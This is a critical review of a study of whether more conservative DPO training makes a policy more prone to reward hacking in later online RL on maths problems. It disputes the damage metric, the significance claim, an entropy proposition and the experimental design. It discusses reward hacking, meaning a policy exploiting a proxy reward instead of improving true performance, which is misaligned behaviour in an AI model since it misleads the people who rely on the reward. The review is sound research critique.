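Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that more cautious offline training increases the danger that a policy will exploit a reward in later online training. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of $\beta$, where a larger value is meant to keep the policy closer to the reference. They then trained each version online on maths problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the proxy reward and the share of correct answers as the true reward.

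Their damage score starts from the gap between the two rewards at step $t$, each divided by its starting value:

$$G(t) = \frac{r_{\text{proxy}}(t)}{|r_{\text{proxy}}(0)| + \epsilon} - \frac{r_{\text{true}}(t)}{|r_{\text{true}}(0)| + \epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny number, about $10^{-7}$, that prevents division by zero. The damage score adds up the gap over the run, counting only the steps at which it is positive. The scores rose with $\beta$:

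| $\beta$ in DPO | Damage score |
|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 |

With only three settings, the scores would come out in this order one time in six even if $\beta$ had no effect, so the reported significance level of below 0.05 can't be right. The paper also derives a recommended $\beta$ from a curve with three adjustable constants fitted to the three points, but such a curve can pass through all three without being correct anywhere else.

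The damage score is a more serious problem. The gap was negative for most of training, which means true reward had grown more than the proxy relative to their starting values. The paper interprets it the opposite way, as the proxy overestimating performance. At the lowest $\beta$, the gap fell as far as −3 million, a number that dividing by a starting value near zero would produce. For example, the gap would be about −3 million if the first evaluation had found no correct answers and a later one found 36%. Every evaluation with a correct answer would then add nothing to the damage score, and the lowest-$\beta$ run would look safe because of how its score was calculated.

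The measurements give little support to the proposed explanation that a high $\beta$ makes the policy's responses less varied, which moves them away from the reward models' training data and leaves more errors to exploit. Entropy was 0.81 to 0.82 for all three policies before online training, and the most conservative policy's responses were slightly closer to the reward models' training data. The data fit the explanation only in that the reward models disagreed more about those responses.

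The paper's proposition that entropy never rises as $\beta$ increases contradicts its own proof, where the derivative is positive or zero, which means that entropy never falls. For example, if two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards are 1 point apart, the optimal policy gives the better one 96% of the time at $\beta = 0.310$ but only 60% of the time at $\beta = 2.379$, so its responses are more varied at the higher $\beta$. If the reference policy isn't uniform, entropy can move in either direction.

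The online stage also differed between runs because its KL penalty weight was proportional to the $\beta$ used in DPO, so any difference in results could come from either stage. A cleaner test would use the same online penalty for every policy, repeat each run several times and report plain accuracy alongside the proxy reward.

There is reason to expect the paradox to reverse for exploits that the preference labels favor. The mild preference for lists in the earlier example multiplies the odds of using a list by about 8 at the DPO optimum for $\beta = 0.310$, but by only 1.3 for $\beta = 2.379$. The less conservative policy would therefore start online training with a stronger habit of using lists, which a biased reward model could reinforce. Sahoo and colleagues didn't track individual exploits, so we can't tell from their runs whether this happened.
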